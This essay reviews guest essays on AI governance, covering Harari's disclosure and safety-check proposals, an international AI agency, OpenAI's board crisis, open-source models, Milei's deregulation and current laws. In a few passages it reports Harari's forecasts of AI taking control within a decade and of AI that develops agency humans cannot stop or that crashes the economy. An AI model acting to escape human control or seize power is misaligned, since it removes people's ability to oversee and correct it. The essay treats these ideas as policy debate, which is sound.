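The 33% figure supports the first half of Harari's argument about intimacy, that people would become attached to chatbots. He deserves credit for this, because few commentators in April 2023 treated such attachment as a mass phenomenon. But the survey contains no evidence that anyone has used these relationships to sell products or win votes, which is what he feared. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though lonely people may be more likely to seek out an AI friend. About 93% of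 those surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person, so for most of them AI has not replaced human friends.

The finding that 68% asked an AI for advice is relevant to Harari's argument about the oracle. But asking an AI for advice is very different from consulting no other source, and the survey doesn't show how many people relied on AI alone.

Harari's claim that AI will take over culture is his vaguest, and no comparable study tests it. Saying that AI can come up with new ideas was bolder in 2023 than it is now. But people still choose which songs, laws and religions to keep, and Harari doesn't explain why they would stop. Farrell and Shalizi would add that a model's output condenses what humans have already written, so we shouldn't expect an "alien" culture from it.

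### Drug trials for chatbots

Harari's remedies are more modest than his fears. He wants companies to put powerful AI tools through safety checks before release, similar to the drug trials that America's Food and Drug Administration requires. He wants the first regulation to be a legal duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

Harari anticipates the objection that slower AI releases would let autocracies get ahead. He argues that unregulated AI would instead cause chaos that helps autocrats and ruins democracies, because democracy is a conversation and conversation depends on language. That July he warned that AI could kill democracies by eroding trust, adding "Maybe dictatorships will be able to manage somehow", as Vanham and Gordon reported in *‘Sapiens’ author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust* (2023).

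Harari's argument only partly answers the fear of falling behind, because he is writing about AI in public use, while people with that fear are mostly thinking of weapons, science and industry. A country could restrict chatbots and still build the strongest models in its laboratories. But public use and research are hard to separate in practice, because companies pay for research partly by selling to the public.

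Harari had a better answer by the end of the London debate. He said that if some countries refuse to ban bots that pose as people, the others should still ban them to protect their own societies. That seems right for disclosure, because a democracy that labels its chatbots loses little if China does not. The argument doesn't apply to safety checks, because they can delay a product while a foreign rival's goes on sale.

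Lemieux objected to the safety checks for a different reason, his distrust of the state. He took the essay seriously, calling it more sophisticated than the usual "Luddite scare", and recast it as two races. In one, people try to uncover the secrets of the universe and build something like intelligence. In the other, they try to educate themselves well enough not to fall for swindlers and tyrants. If the first race finishes before the second, he wrote, the future looks bleak, and he feared that education was losing. But he thought it a tragic illusion that the state would protect people from the robots, because it was more likely to set them on anyone who disobeyed. He wanted AI to stay free and widely shared.

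That is a strong objection to a licensing agency, because officials who can hold back a model have power over its maker, but a weak objection to a disclosure rule. In the debate, Harari compared bots that pose as humans to counterfeit money, which governments ban because trust in real money would otherwise collapse. A classical liberal can support a ban on counterfeiting without wanting the state to run the economy. Lemieux also has no plan for the race he thinks humanity is losing, and sharing AI widely would give it to swindlers too.

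His doubts about the speed of AI progress have not held up well. He thought artificial minds were unlikely to advance quickly because training costs were rising faster than the models' intelligence. Three years later, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos was too capable to release widely.

### Where disclosure rules stand

The disclosure rule predates Harari's essay. Since July 2019, California law has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law covers only deliberate deception on large platforms, and it did little to resolve the issue.

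California added a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect on January 1st 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must state clearly that it is an AI. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is an AI and suggest that they take a break. Operators also need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue.

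The European Union's rule is broader. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, which began to apply on August 2nd 2026, developers must design conversational systems so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Developers must also mark synthetic text, images and sound so that software can detect them, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving developers of systems already on the market more time to do this. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Publishers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Companies that break these rules can face fines of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover.

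Harari has therefore got much of what he asked for first, at least in Europe and California, but it may achieve less than he hoped. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who had written it. The messages shifted opinions by almost ten points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift.

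A label still lets people decide whether a conversation is worth having, which could matter a lot for companionship. But it does nothing about operators who break the law. Harari ended his essay with the lines "This text has been generated by a human. Or has it?" The joke is also a fair objection to his own rule, because a propagandist's bot will claim to be a person even if honest developers label theirs.

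### Suleyman objects to the aliens

In the London debate, Suleyman partly agreed with Harari. He supported a ban on digital impersonation and wanted to keep AI out of electioneering. Minton Beddoes said The Economist had concluded that AI would have little effect on elections in the short term, if only because trust was already so low.

Harari and Suleyman disagreed most sharply about the word "alien". Harari asked the audience to imagine a fleet of highly intelligent aliens arriving in five years, which might or might not cure cancer. He said AI differed only in that these aliens came from the laboratory. *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) quoted a shorter version the same week, in which the threat was "coming from California". Suleyman called the image unhelpful, saying that an alien has agency by default, while AI systems would be tools for narrow settings. Harari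 replied that AI systems potentially have agency, and that it is very hard to stop something cleverer than you from developing it.

*Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, an unsigned piece in the newsletter Electe, takes Suleyman's objection further and answers Harari with one of his own favourite examples. The printing press spread a witch-hunting manual across Europe, but people wrote the manual, bought the pamphlets and ran the trials. Similarly, a social-media algorithm feeds users outrage because a company makes money from their attention. It argues that calling AI an alien excuses the company and leads people to look for guardians when they should be changing incentives.

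The point about responsibility is a good one, but it weakens Harari's wording more than his argument. The false intimacy he describes works just as well if a company or a party directs the chatbot, and he says himself that someone could use it to sell products or politicians. A disclosure rule also doesn't require a class of guardians to decide what is true. Only the idea of a culture that AI makes for itself depends on AI having aims of its own.

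Harari had also begun to doubt his idea of regulating AI the way drugs are regulated. Five months after proposing it, he told Suleyman that the best bet was new institutions with enough talent, money and public trust to react as the technology changed, rather than rigid rules. They talked again in November 2026 for *On the Eve of Abundance* in The Humanist Review, a magazine published by Microsoft, where Suleyman now runs the AI business.

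### From lost trust to misplaced trust

Harari's 2024 book, *Nexus*, offers a theory of those institutions. According to Robinson's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, he divides societies by how well they notice and fix their own mistakes. He considers science and democracy mostly good at this, and religions and dictatorships mostly bad. He argues that AI threatens democracy both through surveillance controlled by a tyrant and through a "digital anarchy" in which nobody can trust anything. The anarchy resembles the social chaos he warned of in the essay. The surveillance complicates his earlier reply about autocracies, since AI can help them control people as well as benefit from chaos in democracies. But he also sees a difficulty for dictators, because they can't imprison an AI.

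By August 2026, when Minton Beddoes interviewed him again, Harari's forecast had become more specific. He said AI would take control within ten years if the race continued at its present pace. He accepted this part of what Elon Musk had told her a few weeks earlier but rejected Musk's claim that it was inevitable, according to the partial Russian transcript in ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026). Harari said humans were still in charge, and he found it absurd that the richest man in the world, who heads one of the biggest AI companies, should ask what he could possibly do about it. He also warned that we might have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028, a remark that El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) put in its headline.

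Much of the interview was about finance. In 2023 Harari had described an AI that invents financial products too complicated for any human to understand, makes billions and then brings down the world economy. He now expected people to hand over financial decisions willingly, because AI would understand the bond market better than they did. Eventually, he thought, they would know as little about the financial system as cows know about the shares and cheque books that govern their lives.

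He had also changed his mind about trust. In the London debate he warned that it would collapse if governments let bots pose as people. In the interview he argued that trust was already moving from people to AI. His examples were people who distrust bankers but trust the algorithms behind cryptocurrencies, and people who distrust journalists but get their news from the algorithms behind social media.

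Neither example is very good. He calls cryptocurrency, in effect, money that AI created, but Bitcoin runs on fixed rules that anyone can read, which is nearly the opposite of a system nobody understands. Plenty of people also scroll through a feed without trusting it. The young people in the Gallup survey who ask AI for advice would have been better evidence.

If he is right that people are coming to trust machines more than humans, his disclosure rule becomes much less effective, because a label only warns people who would trust a human more. That may be why he now asks for more. According to a summary in cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI*, he wants governments to ban legal personhood for AI and to stop AI systems from pretending to be conscious, as well as human. He also wants voters to ask politicians how they will keep companies from selling AI companions to children. The ban on feigned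 consciousness would be the hardest to write. Language models learn from people who describe their feelings all the time, so developers would have to train them not to do the same, and regulators would have to decide when a friendly chatbot was pretending to be conscious.

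## Who should govern AI, according to the guests?

Harari wanted someone to check powerful AI tools before companies released them, but he says little in his essay about who should do it. Other By Invitation guests, most of whom had a stake in the matter, have given answers ranging from a new world body to hardly anyone.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

*The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, by Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, appeared in the same month as Harari's essay. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of language models, had founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought. Reuel was a doctoral student at Stanford and a founding member of KIRA, a think-tank on responsible AI. Neither ran an AI laboratory. Marcus hoped to get the agency built, and soon afterwards he wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations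 Urgently Need to Work Together* that he was gathering collaborators, and asked philanthropists for help.

Marcus and Reuel argued that governments were regulating AI without co-ordination. Governments around the world had passed 37 regulations mentioning AI in a year, and Italy had even banned ChatGPT. Marcus and Reuel thought this patchwork was bad for companies too, which would not want to build a different model for each jurisdiction. They called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency with support from governments, large technology companies, non-profits, universities and the public.

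The agency would do both policy and engineering. An employer might ask ChatGPT to judge a job candidate from their whole file, and nobody could guarantee an unbiased answer. The agency would work out how to handle such uses and develop tools for auditing them. It would also measure the amount of misinformation and the share that comes from AI, work that companies might not find profitable. Its experts would advise on new developments such as AutoGPT, an early program that let amateurs set several AI systems to work on a goal.

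Marcus and Reuel cite two precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose statute 81 countries approved unanimously, has the right to inspect nuclear sites. The International Civil Aviation Organisation only advises its members, which make their own laws. Marcus and Reuel don't choose between these models, which is a large gap, because only the first lets an agency catch a country breaking an agreement. Most of the tasks they describe would suit a research institute, so the nuclear comparison makes their proposal sound tougher than it is.

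They also seem to have overstated their support when they wrote that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said the time for such an agency had come. In The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, Pichai holds only that there should eventually be global guidelines.

The sharpest reply was *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, from Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think-tank. Marcus and Reuel had suggested that the agency could ask how spreading misinformation might be penalised. Reason Foundation objects that a president who wanted to silence critics could then cite the agency's experts as an outside authority. It also rejects the nuclear precedent, because the atomic agency is a body of governments with measurable goals, whereas countless people use AI for purposes that nobody can list in advance.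 It is therefore unclear who would sign an agreement or what inspectors would look at.

The point about speech is a good reason to keep misinformation out of the agency's remit. The point about inspection is weaker, because a treaty could cover only the developers of the strongest models, not their users. Those developers need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a handful of firms make. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, a 2026 Just Security commentary on Anthropic's Mythos model, calls that supply chain the most promising place for governments to exert control. Inspectors could track chips much as they track uranium, though this may not control a model once its developer has released it for anyone to copy.

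Later in 2023 the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined others in calling for international governance, and Marcus wrote that their proposal resembled his and Reuel's in many ways. In 2026 executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed an open letter calling for guardrails and institutions. A critic in Tech Policy Press objected that the letter did not specify who would pay for the guardrails or control the institutions. Marcus and Reuel also had not said who would represent the public in their agency.

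So far, governments have mostly held talks. In September 2026 America announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to the prime minister's office. Either effort could lead to firmer commitments, but neither is close to establishing inspection rights.

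### The board that could not keep its chief executive out

In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024), Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley wanted national governments to act at once. When they joined OpenAI's board, McCauley in 2018 and Toner in 2021, they were cautiously optimistic that the company could show others how to develop AI responsibly. They came to believe that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

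OpenAI began as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence would benefit all of humanity. It later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the non-profit stayed in charge, and its board had a duty to uphold the mission. Toner and McCauley argue that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI.

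On a Friday in November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and by the following Wednesday he was back. Toner and McCauley then left the board.

It is not clear that the dismissal was about safety. The board said in its announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of those five days, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, according to *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. In the week of her By Invitation essay, Toner said that after she co-wrote a paper comparing OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). She said the directors were already seriously discussing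 whether to fire him.

Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in The Economist within days, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. They had commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people, including both women, and went through more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor and Summers added that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

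Toner had said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Taylor and Summers answered that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their answer explains why nobody thought the launch important, but it doesn't show that anyone told the board.

Both sides had reputations to defend. Toner and McCauley had lost the dispute, and Taylor and Summers were vouching for a man they were supposed to supervise. But the review's finding seriously weakens the account in which cautious directors tried to stop a reckless company. If safety was not the reason for Altman's dismissal, his return is poor evidence that OpenAI put profit ahead of safety.

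It does less damage to the argument about self-governance. Whatever their reason, the directors used their legal power to remove the chief executive, but the decision lasted less than a week. A board in that position would struggle to stop him from releasing a profitable product. It is unclear whether money caused the reversal. The staff may have been protecting the value of their shares, or they may have been loyal to Altman and unimpressed by directors who explained themselves so badly. One failure also doesn't show that every design would fail.

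OpenAI has kept the basic design. It announced in October 2025 that its for-profit arm had become a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. The non-profit still appoints the directors. Summers left the board the next month after lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*).

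Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos in 2026 looks like a counterexample to Toner and McCauley's claim that self-governance is unreliable, because no law required the company to hold back a valuable product. Just Security treated the same decision as support for regulation. No government could have stopped Anthropic from selling the model widely, and the next company to build such a model may be less careful. Unauthorised users also reportedly gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has admitted to "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", in an interview that Fortune (2025) quotes. One responsible decision under that pressure shows that self-governance can work, but it may still be unreliable.

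### Two chief executives on Europe's rules

Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which was then giving away its Llama language models, and Daniel Ek ran the music-streaming company Spotify. In *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI* (2024), they argued that Europe had a special opportunity in open-source AI models. Such models let small companies use the latest technology cheaply, keep control of their own data and avoid depending on a few large suppliers. Europe has more open-source developers than America, but Zuckerberg and Ek thought overlapping rules and inconsistent guidance were holding it back.

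Their one worked example concerns privacy. Regulators had told Meta to delay training its models on posts that European adults had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Zuckerberg and Ek say that Meta had broken no law, and that the regulators could not agree on how to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. They warn that AI models would know less about Europe's languages and culture as a result. Meta would also withhold its next Llama model, which could understand images, from Europe. Zuckerberg and Ek call the GDPR a "directive", but it is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member country. This strengthens their complaint, because a single law should have given companies consistent answers.

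The EU's AI Act had come into force earlier that month, but they never name it. They say only that "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms" will stifle innovation, without identifying a rule in the act that would do so. The essay shouldn't be cited as a detailed case against the act.

The Llama example also fits badly with their main argument. They recommend open models because these keep power from concentrating in a few large companies, but here one large company decided whether a continent could have the model. Regulatory uncertainty may have been a good reason for the decision, but Meta still made it, and announcing it in The Economist put pressure on the regulators.

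In *Spotify & Meta Love Open Source AI and the DMA, Wait*, Siegler found the essay muddled and could not tell which opinions were Ek's and which were Zuckerberg's. The essay doesn't mention the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the largest technology platforms. Ek had championed the law in Spotify's long fight with Apple, while the EU was using it against Meta. Siegler thought the distinction between known and theoretical harms let Ek support rules for Apple and oppose them for AI. Siegler summed this up as "regulation for thee, but not for me". He added that Ek might have done better to write with Mistral, a French company that builds open models.

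This is a fair criticism of the authors, but Siegler says he doesn't disagree with them about AI. They needed to answer the objection that nobody can take an open model back. If researchers discover a dangerous ability after a model is public, a new rule will not remove the copies, so waiting until a harm is known is riskier with open models than with most products. This concern was fairly abstract in 2024, but became much less so once Anthropic had built Mythos.

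Meta said in April 2025 that it would begin training on Europeans' public posts, so the delay they complained of lasted about a year. The company still releases open models. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 it launched Muse Glimmer, a family small enough to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with it, arguing again that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. This time he complained about American restrictions, which he thought helped foreign laboratories. But laptop models are rarely a company's best, so the launch is weak evidence that Meta is still willing to give away its strongest work.

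European policy has moved some way towards Zuckerberg and Ek's position. The EU now has an Open Source Strategy, part of a package on technological sovereignty. According to *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), the question is now how to build the structures to support open-source AI, not whether Europe should support it. But the aim of a "sovereign" AI future may suit Mistral better than Meta, since relying on models from California would hardly make Europe more independent.

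### Milei's case for leaving AI alone

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and his minister for deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, wrote *It's the regulators who need to be tamed, not big business* for the issue of January 17th 2026. Most of the essay is about competition policy, with AI as one example. They expect AI to free the world from the limits of the human brain, as the Industrial Revolution freed it from the limits of muscle. Both men were trying to attract AI companies to Argentina.

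They start from Adam Smith's pin factory. Large firms can often produce more cheaply than small ones, so breaking them up raises costs and makes innovation less rewarding. They argue that a dominant firm does no lasting harm as long as others can enter its market. If the only airline on a route charges too much, its profits will attract competitors. Nokia once led in mobile phones, then BlackBerry, until the iPhone displaced them both. They think it is usually governments that keep competitors out, with licences and quotas. They therefore want AI companies in Argentina to operate "unmolested", and call regulating the industry to prevent dominant firms "growth suicide".

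Milei and Sturzenegger's most original idea is to make regulators compete. A government can let a regulated and an unregulated market exist side by side, with rules ensuring that customers know which one they are using. If the regulator is useful, people will choose firms it has authorised; otherwise they will ignore it. Milei and Sturzenegger say that Argentina tried this with several financial instruments, and that the unregulated market flourished while fees fell in the regulated one.

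In February The Economist printed a reader's reply, *Why the human brain is more important than AI* (Eyre, 2026). Eyre objected that AI makes people more dependent on the brain's health and judgment, because someone still has to steer. He also thought that government should work with business instead of leaving it alone. He runs the Global Brain Economy Initiative, which fits his emphasis on brains. His first objection is partly about a figure of speech, and his second contradicts Milei without giving much of a reason.

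A stronger objection is that choice protects only the person who chooses. An investor who buys an unregulated bond risks his own money, but a hospital attacked by hackers using an unregulated AI model never agreed to the risk. Milei and Sturzenegger do discuss costs and benefits that fall on outsiders. They describe a company that conditions bees to pollinate particular crops, so that fruit growers can buy a service they once got by luck from nearby beekeepers. The example works because growers and beekeepers can find each other and agree on a price, which a hospital can't do with a hacker it has never heard of.

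Their argument about dominant firms depends on how easily competitors can enter the market. At the frontier of AI, the cost of chips may keep competitors out even where the government doesn't. And since their argument is mainly against breaking up or restraining large firms, it does little to weaken the case for safety tests.

Milei went further in June in an essay for the *Financial Times*, again written with Sturzenegger. He promised to keep AI unregulated and to create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would run, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026). His model was the Dutch East India Company of 1602, which he credited with introducing limited liability. The company is an odd model for an opponent of barriers to entry, because the Dutch state had given it a monopoly on trade with Asia. Only a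 state can grant corporate status, so Milei was asking for a new law as well as less regulation.

Harari replied in the same newspaper that legal personhood would give AI agents "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems. He warned of an "AI-state" whose people could be ruled by non-human corporations, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). Milei thanked him for joining the debate and promised an answer.

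The bill is less radical than either man made it sound. Even its most autonomous kind of company needs a human legal representative and, when it is formed, a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. Harari's fear is more about where such a law might lead. In August Milei proudly shared an Economist column that mentioned him, but the column cited his plan as an example of the danger of giving AI legal rights, as El Mostrador's *Milei celebra mención en The Economist* (2026) pointed out. The plan was still a bill in late September, when Culshaw (2026), in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”*, reported that technology analysts were calling it a leap into the void.

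### What the laws require so far

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Both require developers of the most advanced models to disclose what those models can do. California's law focuses on catastrophes, with a threshold of 50 deaths or more than $1bn in damage. But, as Just Security noted, neither law lets a regulator stop a release or specifies how far a company must reduce a danger. The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks but doesn't specify by how much. Toner and McCauley have therefore gained some of the regulation they wanted, but companies still decide how much risk is acceptable.

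From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year. Its law is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors, like OpenAI's board in practice, will be unable to overrule a chief executive, but staff can't erase their findings by threatening to resign.

Three states now have three different laws, the kind of patchwork Marcus and Reuel complained about in 2023. Zuckerberg and Ek made the same complaint about Europe, but they wanted simpler rules rather than a world agency. Milei and Sturzenegger should find the laws of California and New York easier to accept than their rhetoric suggests, because their own scheme for competing markets depends on transparency rules.

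They would like the three main proposals before America's Congress in early December 2026 much less. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws, so the patchwork of state laws would remain. A power to block models would come closest to what Toner and McCauley's argument requires, and it would matter most for the open models that Zuckerberg defends. A regulator who spots a danger late can still order a company to switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but blocking an open model is only useful before its release.
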